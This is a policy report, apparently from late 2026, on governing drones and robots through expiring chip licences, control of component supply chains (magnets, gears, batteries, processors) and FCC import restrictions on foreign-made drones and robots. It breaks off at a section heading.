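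The most detailed designs for expiring licences are for the chips that train and run AI models in data centres. Their proponents want to make stolen or smuggled chips useless, or to let governments slow AI development in an emergency. Under one approach, offline licensing, a chip can do a fixed amount of work before it needs a new licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as temporary passwords. When one runs out, the chip shuts down or slows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the chip doesn't need an internet connection, since someone can bring the licence on a physical drive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, and calls the result a "controllable pause button".

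James Petrie, a researcher behind several of these designs, began with firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. His *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) gives the example of a signed licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles on one particular chip. At two billion cycles a second, the licence would last just under six days. Petrie thought that firmware licensing could be ready within 12 months in the best case, and that an update could add it to chips already sold.

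Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated off-switches built into hardware as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari mentions an Intel product that already licenses chip features commercially. However, making such a lock hold against an owner with time, money and physical access to the chip remains an unsolved problem.

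*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip, because a firmware lock gives attackers a single point to concentrate on. Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authority that grants permission. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing. The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip starts locked.

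Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip with 80 billion transistors. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie wants to deter a secret project with a billion dollars that aims to unlock at least 10,000 chips. His design may well be strong enough to do that, but it exists only on paper. He also notes that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips.

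*5G CATS* (2026) shows why a lock of this kind has to tolerate occasional failed checks. It describes a system that uses timed radio exchanges to check chips for smuggling. The system's predecessor erased a chip's key after a failed check, so the chip could never start again. Legitimate chips fail about one check in a thousand, so if a single failure were enough to erase the key, a legitimate chip would have a 63% chance of losing it within 1,000 checks. The new system instead grants a short lease after each successful check. If the lease lapses, the chip halts until it passes another check.

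Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests a much blunter scheme in *d/acc* (2025). He wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI becomes too dangerous. Industrial AI hardware would run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not exempt a favoured army or company from a shutdown.

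That feature makes the scheme useless against theft, because a captured drone could use the same published signatures as every other drone. Petrie's blocks each need their own licence, so the authority can cut off a single stolen chip. Buterin's version would make more sense for halting a whole class of machines at once. He would not apply it to consumer hardware, which seems to rule out household robots. He calls it a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what a supercomputer does today.

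### Moving the designs to a robot

All these chip designs are for data centres, and nobody could simply install one in a drone. In a data centre, the AI chip is what a thief wants, so it makes sense to lock the chip itself. If a drone's AI chip were locked but its much cheaper flight controller were not, a person could still fly the drone into a tank, even though the drone could no longer identify one.

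Small control chips also have less room for defences. A thousand of Petrie's blocks would need up to 40 million transistors, a tiny fraction of an H100's total but possibly more than the rest of a simple flight-control chip contains. His protection against physical tampering relies partly on advanced chips having features too small for most common chip-editing tools, but control chips and motor drivers usually have much coarser features. Ansari likewise warns that security designed for data centres may not work on small devices in hostile surroundings.

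Frequent power loss is another difficulty. A data-centre chip can run for months without a restart, so resetting its allowance to zero at power-on does little harm. A quadcopter loses power whenever its battery is changed, perhaps every half hour, and would need a new licence each time. This is manageable at a base but much harder for a crew in a trench. The quadcopter's chip could store its allowance while the power is off, but the designer would then have to prevent anyone from copying the memory and restoring it after the allowance ran out.

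A stored allowance is one answer to the problem of the missile in the bunker. If the licence counts hours of flight instead of days, the drone doesn't need a running clock. A ten-hour licence would cover twenty half-hour flights, whether the crew made them this week or next year. But a captor could also store the drone and use its remaining hours whenever he liked.

Unlike a chip in a data centre, a robot also needs a safe state to enter when its licence runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) raises the possibility of a basic set of safe actions that a chip can always perform, even without a licence. For a drone, these might include landing and flying home. It would be better still to check before take-off that the licence will outlast the flight.

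A robot's licence can also be narrower than a chip's. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, would tie each permission to one robot, one type of task and one site. A robot with permission to move boxes in a warehouse would need a separate one to work in a care home, even though its abilities are the same in both places. The proposal would record certificates on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. But *ARC* acknowledges that such a record shows only that a certificate once existed, and the permission may have been withdrawn since. An expiry date limits how long a withdrawn certificate can be mistaken for a valid one.

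Dedicated hardware inside an autonomous weapon can enforce a limit loaded before launch or let a permission lapse on time, but it can't act on a decision made at headquarters after the link is lost. Once a weapon is out of contact, its operators can revoke permission only by not renewing its licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it proposes putting legal limits on such hardware so that a revocation takes effect even where communications are down.

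### Where to put the lock

A designer can put the licence check in any of four places on a drone. Each placement stops something different, and someone can bypass any of them by replacing the right part.

| Place | What stops when the licence ends | What a captor would have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Navigation and target recognition, and all flight if the same chip controls it | The computer and its software |
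| Motor driver | Movement | The driver for every motor |
| Battery manager | All electrical power | The battery pack and its electronics |
| Weapon release | The weapon, while the drone can still fly | The release mechanism |

A standard battery is easy to replace. Replacing the motor drivers would take far longer in a humanoid robot, which may have thirty actuators with the electronics sealed inside, than in a quadcopter with four motors. Designers can make replacement harder by having the parts check one another's signatures, so that a drone won't fly with an unknown battery or motor driver. But armies in the field repair drones with parts from broken ones, and these checks would hinder such repairs unless the crews could approve the new combination of parts themselves.

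The price of a replacement also limits what a lock can achieve against theft. If unlocking a captured drone costs more than buying a new one, the captor will buy a new one, so even a perfect lock on a $500 quadcopter can't deprive him of much more than $500. Locks against theft are worth more on machines that the captor can neither buy nor build, such as tanks, large missiles and perhaps advanced humanoids.

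A lock in the motor driver that a thief could remove in an hour might still be a good defence against a malfunction in the machine's own software, because a faulty program can't unscrew the driver. This holds only if the program also can't reprogram the lock or obtain a renewal.

### How long a licence should last

A worked example can put numbers on the trade-off between stopping captured drones and keeping the owner's fleet flying. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, each of which tries to renew its licence once a day. Each attempt fails 30% of the time, and the failures are independent, so one drone's bad luck says nothing about another's, or about its own the next day. These figures are only an illustration. A successful renewal lasts for *n* days from that moment, which means that a drone sits idle only if its last *n* attempts have all failed:

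idle drones = 10,000 × 0.3ⁿ

About 3,000 drones are idle at any time with a one-day licence, 270 with a three-day licence and about 2 with a seven-day licence. But a longer licence also lets an enemy use a captured drone for longer, up to the full length of the licence after its last renewal. On these numbers, three days looks like a poor compromise and seven looks excellent, unless the army expects to lose many drones to an enemy who can reuse them within the week. An attack drone needs only one flight to do its damage, so even a one-day licence helps only if the captor takes more than a day to get the drone working.

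A longer licence makes sense because failures tend to come together. A storm, a broken satellite terminal or a jammer blocks every attempt, however often the drones try. If failures were independent, the army would do better to have the drones try every hour. The chance of 24 failures in a row would be about 3 in 10 trillion, so even a one-day licence would keep virtually the whole fleet in the air.

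If the enemy jams all licence renewals for a week, each drone can run only until its current licence expires, and the number still able to operate falls as follows.

| Licence | Idle on an ordinary day | Idle after 1 day of jamming | Idle after 3 days | Idle after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 days | 270 | 900 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 2 | 7 | 81 | 10,000 |

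With a seven-day licence, the problem is hard to see until late in the week. Only 900 of the 10,000 drones are idle after five days of jamming and 3,000 after six, but all are idle on the seventh day. An enemy who knew the licence's length could time an attack for the seventh day. Once the jamming ended, 70% of the fleet would recover at the first attempt, but that might be too late.

The same assumption can mislead designers who use it to set an alarm. *5G CATS* flags a chip as suspicious if it fails nine or more of 1,000 checks. If failures are independent and average one per 1,000 checks, about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks will raise a false alarm. But a burst of interference that spoiled nine checks in a row would also raise one.

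To deal with broken connections, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or a hand-carried storage device. For drones, it would be more convenient to deliver the licence through the charging cable, since they have to return to charge anyway. Radio jamming would then no longer block renewals, and a captured drone would have nowhere to renew its licence.

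The charger needs a supply of licences too. If it receives them by radio, an enemy can jam that link instead. If it holds a month's supply, troops who overrun the base can keep the captured drones flying for a month. The US military faces a similar problem with PAL codes and, according to Bellovin, stores them encrypted at air bases. An army could also encrypt its stored licences and send the decryption key in instalments short enough for a courier to carry or an operator to read out over a field telephone.

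## Restricting motors, batteries and chips

A government can block the sale of parts that a manufacturer needs, such as magnets or battery cells, so that it builds fewer machines or takes longer to build them. Unlike a licence, which can stop an existing machine, this restriction leaves machines already in service running until they need spares.

A supply cutoff can take months or years to shrink a fleet substantially. Suppose an army builds 1,000 drones a month and loses 10% of its fleet each month. The fleet will settle at 10,000, where losses equal production. If a foreign government then cuts off the motors and the factory has three months' stock, the fleet stays the same size for three months. It then shrinks by 10% a month and takes another six or seven months to halve. Warehouse robots wear out more slowly. At 2% a month, a fleet would take almost three years to halve, and longer if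 mechanics stripped broken robots for parts.

If the army can still get half the motors it wants, its fleet gradually shrinks towards 5,000 and stays there. Denying an army parts can therefore limit both the size of its fleet and how fast it grows.

### What makes a part a chokepoint

A part is a chokepoint if its sellers can refuse to supply it and so limit how many machines other people build. This requires that few companies or countries make the part, that it has no close substitute, that new producers would need years to get started, and that sellers can trace the part well enough to stop customers from passing it on.

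A large market share is not enough, because robot makers may need only a sliver of what remains. Suppose the restricting countries make a share *s* of the world's output, and a fraction *f* of their own sales leaks to forbidden buyers through middlemen. The supply still within reach, as a share of world output, is

(1 − *s*) + *f* × *s*

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 2%, this comes to 11.8%. Robot makers who can outbid all other buyers will run short only if they need more than that. They often can, because the maker of a $30,000 robot can absorb a higher magnet price more easily than the maker of a $30 loudspeaker.

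### How many robots need parts

Humanoid robots still number in the tens of thousands. The market research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, including 5,168 from the Chinese company AgiBot (TechNode, 2026). Estimates of China's share that year range from about 80% to 90%. The bank Barclays put it at around 85% (Fortune, 2026). *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, counts 12,800 Chinese humanoids, about 90% of the total.

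Shipments then grew several-fold. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, and ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count for the first nine months passed 38,000. GDN Online (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 in the first half and attributed more than 97% of them to Chinese makers. A Chinese industry committee claims that China alone shipped over 40,000 in the same six months, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The committee may define humanoids more loosely, and as an industry body it has reasons to prefer a large number.

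By Counterpoint's estimates, makers have shipped about 54,000 humanoid robots since the start of 2025. A ban on parts now would not disable any of them.

### Magnets

Rare earths are metals used in the strongest permanent magnets, which let a small motor produce a lot of force. Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, help a magnet keep its strength when it gets hot. China makes more than 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026).

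But robots use few magnets. If each humanoid needs 3 kilograms (an assumption for illustration), the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects makers to ship in 2026 need 150 tonnes. China sent the United States an average of 479 tonnes of magnets a month in the first half of 2026, so ten days of those shipments would be enough for every humanoid shipped worldwide that year. A million humanoids a year would need 3,000 tonnes, about half of what China exports to all countries in a typical month. A control on magnets would be much harder to evade at that scale.

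In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and some of the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier, according to GDN Online. Carmakers had to cut production. Telegraph India's *China's rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025) reports that China then reached trade deals with the United States and the European Union, and that exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August. Over the first nine months of the year, exports were only 7.5% lower than in the same period of 2024.

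A fairly small shortfall over nine months did so much damage because it came all at once and many factories could not wait. A robot maker with six months of magnets in stock might hardly have been affected. Cutting off supply works best when customers do not expect it, and those caught once are likely to hold more stock the next time.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2025 that China's export licences had affected Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla was developing, because its arm actuators use permanent magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence (2025). The motors must fit in the small space inside an arm without overheating. China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. A Shanghai lawyer quoted by Fortune expected licences for US shipments to take at least six months.

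By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025. Magnets were not the only obstacle. Musk has called the hand the hardest part of the robot to design, and Tesla was still asking suppliers for revised samples of other parts.

### The Chinese rules now in force

In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, then suspended them in November after President Trump met President Xi. One suspended rule, the Chinese commerce ministry's *Announcement of the Decision to Implement Controls on Exports* (2025), would require foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before re-exporting certain goods that contain Chinese rare earths. It was meant to improve traceability, the condition that magnets meet least well.

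China extended the suspension by two months in November 2026, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended a separate ban on selling several critical minerals to the United States, but general licensing and the ban on sales to the US military both remain, according to the analyst Bonnie Glaser, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

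| Chinese control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths and some magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Ban on exports to US military users | In force |
| Wider controls on rare earths, lithium batteries and superhard materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

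A civilian robot maker in the United States can still buy Chinese magnets under licence, but a company that makes armed drones for the Pentagon cannot lawfully get magnets from China for those drones.

Magnet supply to the United States has not returned to normal. It was 479 tonnes a month in early 2026, down from 586 tonnes in 2022–24. But Bloomberg's figures exclude magnets inside finished products, so a US company that switched from importing magnets to importing complete motors would appear to have lost its supply.

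Raw materials have also become more expensive. The average price of China's exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds rose from about $7,600 a tonne in the first ten months of 2025 to about $12,100 in the same months of 2026, calculated from the export values and weights in ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). Part of that rise may come from a shift towards more expensive metals.

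### Doing without Chinese magnets

High prices should attract new producers, but anyone who builds a magnet plant outside China risks a fall in prices when the restrictions end. S&P Global reports that if trade tensions ease, prices could fall and undermine billions of dollars of investment in other supply chains, because Western projects struggle to match Chinese costs. China can thus protect its position by restricting supply for a few months and then relaxing the controls, which causes a shortage for buyers but doesn't assure new rivals that prices will stay high long enough for them to repay their loans.

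The other way to avoid the restrictions is to use a motor without rare earths. In September 2026 Musk said that the motor in Tesla's self-driving taxi, the Cybercab, contained none and gave the car the same range. David Zhang, of an engineering association in Shanghai, called it largely a "commercial concept" and doubted that anyone yet knew whether it could match conventional motors, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla has a rare-earth-free motor* (2026).

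Even if a motor without rare earths performs well in a car, it may not suit a robot, because such motors tend to be larger or heavier for the same force. A car has room for a larger motor, but a robot's forearm has very little, and extra weight shortens a quadcopter's flight.

### Gears and screws

A motor small enough for a robot's elbow spins fast but produces little turning force, so the joint needs gears that trade speed for force. Many robots use strain-wave gears. A flexible toothed ring sits inside a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth, and the motor presses the flexible ring into an oval so that it meshes at two opposite points. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid one 202, each turn of the motor moves the output by two teeth. The motor therefore turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets nearly 100 times the motor's turning force, with the rest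 lost to friction.

Evan Beard, who runs the US robot maker Standard Bots, told Congress that nearly every robot arm in the world contains a strain-wave gear, which Americans invented but a Japanese company now owns and makes (Beard, 2026). Other suppliers make that company less of a chokepoint. Taiwanese companies are preparing to supply strain-wave gears and complete joints for Tesla's Optimus robot (Zafar, 2026), and China has suppliers as well. Beard also mentioned a rumour that Chinese makers of gears and motors earn margins of just 4%, which he said no American investor would accept (Standard Bots, *CEO Evan Beard To Congress*). He was asking for subsidies, so he had an interest in making the competition sound brutal, but margins that low would keep newcomers out.

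The supply of screws is more concentrated. Some humanoids bend a leg by turning a threaded shaft, which pushes a nut along its length. In a ball screw, steel balls roll between the shaft and the nut to reduce friction. A roller screw uses threaded rollers instead and can bear heavier loads. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS.

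Germany and Japan might therefore be able to hold back Chinese humanoids for a while. But a robot with a cheaper screw still works, though less precisely, and MERICS expects that Chinese companies may eventually replace the foreign parts. Restricting gears and screws would do little to limit quadcopters, because their rotors usually sit directly on the motor shaft.

### The price of replacing everything at once

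Robot makers outside China depend on Chinese suppliers for most of the robot's body. According to MERICS, China accounts for 63% of the key companies that supply humanoid parts, although this figure doesn't measure how much they produce. Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's Optimus would cost about $131,000 to build without Chinese parts, compared with $46,000 with them, according to Money.bg's *Мрежа от китайски фирми прави новия робот на Tesla възможен*. Tesla is aiming for about $20,000.

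A warehouse operator comparing a robot's price with a worker's wages would probably not buy one at $131,000, but an army might. Denying cheap parts can thus ruin a commercial robot industry while a military programme continues, though smaller and more expensive. If the purpose is to keep armed robots scarce, this is almost the opposite of the intended effect.

Tesla's behaviour since the magnet shortage suggests that low cost is a strong draw. *Under the skin of America’s humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) reports that a year after the shortage, Tesla was assembling a team in China to work with makers of sensors, motors and other parts. The company has also lined up Taiwanese suppliers, so it seems to be adding alternatives without giving up the Chinese ones.

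### Batteries and the Skydio case

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, a US drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's National Fire Agency. Skydio's only battery supplier was a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, and the Chinese government ordered it to stop supplying the company, according to DIGITIMES. The factory belongs to TDK, a Japanese company, but a government can give orders to foreign-owned factories on its territory.

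Skydio had already moved most of its supply chain out of China, but batteries were one of the few components it still sourced there. DRONELIFE (2024) reports that Skydio had a substantial stock but limited customers to one battery per drone. The company expected new suppliers to start in spring 2025, about six months after the sanctions.

Rationing batteries cut flying time rather than the number of drones. Suppose a drone flies for 30 minutes and its battery takes 90 minutes to recharge. With one battery, it can fly for a quarter of the day, and with four in rotation it can fly almost continuously. Rationing did not affect the drones and spare batteries that customers already owned.

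China sanctioned Skydio in a dispute over Taiwan, but the sanctions could also have harmed Ukraine, which had asked the company for thousands of its X10 drones, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*. A state that restricts parts may harm buyers with whom it has no dispute.

Skydio's trouble came from relying on one factory. It doesn't show that battery cells in general are a chokepoint, because Japan and South Korea also have large cell makers. The six-month gap may be shorter than usual, since Skydio was already developing other suppliers when the sanctions arrived. Robbins (2026) says in *Testimony of Michael Robbins* that changing a part means approving a new supplier, redesigning the aircraft and certifying it again, which often takes years. He heads AUVSI, a trade association for makers of drones and robots, and was arguing against hasty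 limits on parts.

Electric cars make cells especially hard to withhold from robots. If a humanoid's battery stores 2 kilowatt-hours and a car's stores 60, one car contains enough cells for 30 robots. The 50,000 humanoids of 2026 would need the cells of fewer than 1,700 cars. BYD, a Chinese carmaker, sold 2.26 million electric cars in 2025, an average of about 1,700 every six and a half hours.

### The processor on board

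A robot that navigates on its own needs to interpret video as it moves. Nvidia, the US chip designer, sells small computers called Jetson modules for this purpose. Most major Chinese robot companies work with Nvidia's products in some way, and Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech were among the first to receive the latest module, Jetson Thor, according to MERICS.

US export controls have focused on chips for training AI models in data centres. Jetson modules are powerful but less suited to training, because they have relatively little memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) and can't connect to other chips to form a large cluster. MERICS thinks the United States may yet restrict robot chips as they improve.

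Such a ban would disrupt Chinese developers at first. They train their robots in Nvidia's simulators and write software for Nvidia's chips, so they would have to rewrite and retest much of that software. But they could adapt by using a slower processor and accepting a clumsier robot, or by putting two slower processors in the machine. A robot in a factory with good radio coverage could also send its video to a computer elsewhere for processing. And AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models, so a chip that is too slow now may be fast enough in two years.

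For weapons, a processor ban has one advantage over the other bans, which is that it restricts autonomy directly. A quadcopter without an AI chip needs a person to choose its target, in flight or beforehand. Denying magnets would reduce remotely piloted and autonomous drones alike, while denying chips might push an army back towards human pilots. However, a chip ban would also give an advantage to any army that learned to recognise a truck with a cheap chip, which is far easier than a household robot's task such as folding laundry.

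Processors are small and valuable, which makes them easy to smuggle. But every one carries a manufacturer's name and can carry a serial number. Unlike a magnet, a processor could also be designed with the kind of expiring licence that Petrie proposed for data-centre chips.

### Electronics for Russian drones

Western governments have restricted sales of electronics to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Ukrainian investigators have kept finding Western chips in downed Russian drones.

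Buyers have reason to persist when a restricted part is cheap, because even a large mark-up and fairly good enforcement barely affect how many drones a country can afford. If a long-range drone costs $50,000 and contains $200 worth of restricted chips, a middleman who triples the price of the chips adds $400, or 0.8%, to the cost of the drone. If customs officers also seize one parcel in five, the buyer has to order 25% more parcels to receive the same number. Delays may matter more than the added expense if a missing chip holds up an assembly line.

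A country under restrictions can also find a partner to make the whole machine. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned three entities and one person for helping to develop and produce Russia's Garpiya long-range attack drone. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the United States had previously penalised Chinese entities for supplying critical inputs, but this was the first time it had penalised them for working directly with Russian companies to develop and produce complete weapons.

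These were secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with the target. They extend a country's controls beyond its borders, but only to the extent that the foreigners depend on its banks or customers. A small trading company that sells nothing to the United States has little to lose, and its owner can register another one.

Keeping chips from Russia is much harder than restricting magnets was during the 2025 shortage. Nearly all the world's magnets come from China, so China could slow every shipment at its own ports. After leaving the factory, a common chip may pass through several countries and a dozen owners before someone solders it into a drone.

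### The motor in the washing machine

Drones depend most on parts that are cheap, common and useful. A drone and a washing machine, for example, can use the same kind of brushless motor, with the same magnets. The dual-use objection is that restricting the motor would hurt everyone who makes washing machines, but if a government exempted washing machines, drone makers would claim to be making them.

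One reply is to control only high-performance grades. China's export rules for drones have partly done this since 2023 by requiring licences for certain engines, cameras and radios that exceed set limits. Its 2025 magnet rules covered only magnets containing dysprosium, terbium or other controlled rare earths. But those magnets have the same customs code as ordinary ones. Customs officers could not tell them apart by sight and held shipments while they checked what the magnets contained, according to SMM (2025), a Chinese metals information service. The control therefore stopped a good deal of trade that it wasn't meant to cover.

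Engineers can also design around a grade limit. If motors above a certain power need a licence, a drone maker can fit six motors just below the limit instead of four above it.

A government could instead watch for large orders. A thousand humanoids with thirty actuators each need 30,000 motors. An order of that size from an unknown company would look suspicious, but the same order split among thirty companies would not. To detect split orders, the government would need a register of who really owns each buyer, and even then it couldn't catch an appliance maker that quietly resells some of its motors.

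Controlling finished assemblies looks more promising. Customs officers can recognise a complete robot joint, which has its motor, gears and electronics in one casing. Such joints are of no use in appliances like washing machines, so few other industries would suffer. Some buyers do have harmless uses for them, but these buyers are few enough to license one by one. For example, Disney's walking model of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, uses Unitree parts to move its neck and legs, according to Huang. The control would hurt companies that cannot make their own joints, but those that can assemble them from separately bought motors and gears would lose only some time and quality.

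Whole robots are even easier to identify, and Robbins wants Congress to act against finished Chinese robots but only study the parts. He aims to keep distrusted robots out of the United States, not to reduce the number worldwide. Even a finished robot can be dual-use. Robbins cites an experiment in which US Marines fired a rocket from a Chinese-made four-legged robot that anyone could have bought online.

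### Which part comes closest

| Part | Few producers | No close substitute | Slow entry | Traceable sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | Yes, over 90% from China | Largely, where space is tight | Yes | Poor |
| Precision gears and screws | Screws yes, gears less so | For precise work | Moderate, and new gear suppliers are appearing | Fair for complete joints |
| Battery cells | No | Other cells, after a redesign | Slow, but rivals already exist | Poor |
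| AI processors | At the top end | Slower chips or remote control | Slow at the top end | Fair, if makers record serial numbers |

Magnets best meet the conditions for restriction, and battery cells are the worst candidate. Nearly all robots and electric drones need magnets, one country makes almost all of them, and new producers struggle to compete. Magnets are hard to trace, but this matters less as robot production grows, because the quantities become too large to hide among magnets bought for loudspeakers and power tools.

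China controls the supply of magnets and also builds most of the world's humanoids. It can withhold magnets to slow Tesla, but it has no reason to slow AgiBot, which is Chinese. Germany, Japan and the United States could withhold screws and processors from Chinese makers, but their technical hold on these parts is weaker than China's on magnets, and Chinese companies are working to end their dependence. Each side can therefore delay the other's humanoids by some months or years. To limit the total number worldwide, China would have to ration magnets to its own factories. Unless it did, the other three countries would gain little by withholding screws and processors.

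## Keeping out machines and parts from distrusted suppliers

A government can also keep foreign robots and parts out of its own market because it fears that the supplier might spy through them, take control of them or switch them off. Such exclusion succeeds only if the machines that buyers get instead are harder for an enemy to control, whereas withholding magnets or screws succeeds if the other side ends up with fewer machines.

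The main US tool is the Covered List, kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications. Nearly all electronic devices give off some radio energy, so most need the FCC's authorization before anyone may import or sell them. Equipment on the list cannot get a new authorization.

The FCC can add a product to the list only after Congress or a national security body finds that the product poses an unacceptable risk. The FCC then updates the list without re-examining the evidence, usually on the next business day. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company may have to appeal within the FCC before a court will consider its case. Early entries named particular companies, such as the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them.

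### Drones and their parts

On 22 December 2025 the FCC listed all foreign-made drones and their "critical components". Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026) gives eight kinds of component, along with their software:

- data transmission devices
- communications systems
- flight controllers
- ground control stations and hand-held controllers
- navigation systems
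- sensors and cameras
- batteries and battery management systems
- motors

A flight controller or data link is an obvious place to hide a remote command, and a battery management system could cut the power. A bare motor can't receive commands, so listing motors among restricted parts makes more sense as protection against a supply cutoff, like the one that left Skydio short of batteries, than against remote shutdown.

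On 7 January 2026 the Pentagon exempted two groups of products until 1 January 2027. The first is drones and parts on its Blue UAS List, which have passed cybersecurity and hardware assessments. The second is "domestic end products", a term from federal purchasing rules that generally means products made in a US factory, with US components making up more than 65% of the total component cost.

The FCC removed toy drones from the list in June. In July it proposed to stop further imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already authorized, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Listing the Chinese drone maker DJI seems to have had a large effect on trade. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that China's exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60–70% in a year after the FCC listed the company.

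### Mobile robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A robot must meet every one of these conditions:

- It can move on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
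- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), counting any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- Software, on the robot or elsewhere, controls its navigation, movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

The definition's minimum connection speed makes more sense for addressing spying than remote disabling. Streaming video requires a fairly fast link, but a signed stop command might need only 1,000 bits. A robot with a link of 10 kilobits per second would fall outside the definition, yet it could receive that command in a tenth of a second.

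The definition excludes connected cars (which the Commerce Department regulates), rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, some medical devices and fixed industrial arms. It still covers many household products. According to National Law Review, the FCC has confirmed that it covers robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers if they meet the conditions.

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the same domestic test that the Pentagon used for drones. Suppose a company builds a humanoid in Ohio from $20,000 worth of parts, $12,000 of them American. The American share is 60%, so the robot counts as foreign. If the company swaps $1,200 worth of Chinese gears for American ones at the same price, the share rises to 66% and the robot qualifies as domestic. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Swapping the gears doesn't change who wrote the software. A foreign radio module is a much better place than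 a gear to hide a remote-disable switch, but at $40 it would make up only 0.2% of the cost of the parts.

Lawyers disagree about whether off-the-shelf products are exempt from the cost test, as they generally are in federal purchasing. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the ban, thinks they aren't, because that exemption applies only when the government is the buyer. He wants the FCC to settle the question.

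### What stays legal

In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) said that people may keep using robots they already own, and that shops may keep importing and selling models it had authorized before the listing. The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid popular with researchers, therefore remains on sale. The listing also does not affect purchases by the federal government. Companies and research institutions can import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing and development, though the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40.

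Older models must stay identical to the version the FCC authorized, but the FCC has waived this rule for some software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Makers can use the waiver to fix security holes, but it also leaves a distrusted maker with an update channel to every robot it has sold.

### Conditional approval

A maker can avoid the ban by obtaining conditional approval, a government finding that a device or class of devices doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. For robots, only the Pentagon can grant it. Makers have until 1 January 2028 to apply. They must disclose anyone who owns 5% or more of the company, the origin of the firmware and every component, and who is responsible for software updates. They must also submit a plan, with dates, for manufacturing in the United States and report on it every quarter.

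The answers would help an investigator work out who could send a disabling update, but neither they nor a promise to build a factory would show what the code does. National Law Review describes the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than to a technical security audit. Some technical checking does occur. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Removes 4 Drones From Covered List After DOW Approval* reports that one drone maker and one maker of robotic floor cleaners must meet updated product-vetting requirements as well as carry out their manufacturing plans.

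The first robots to gain approval, on 9 September 2026, were four Husqvarna lawn mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) names several more from October, including automated guided vehicles from the South Korean company T-Robotics. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that by late November, 71 companies had approvals for drones, routers, power inverters or robots, and that the average review took 24 days, down from 40. That is enough time to check ownership papers, but not much for searching a robot's chips and code for a hidden switch.

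### Other changes since September

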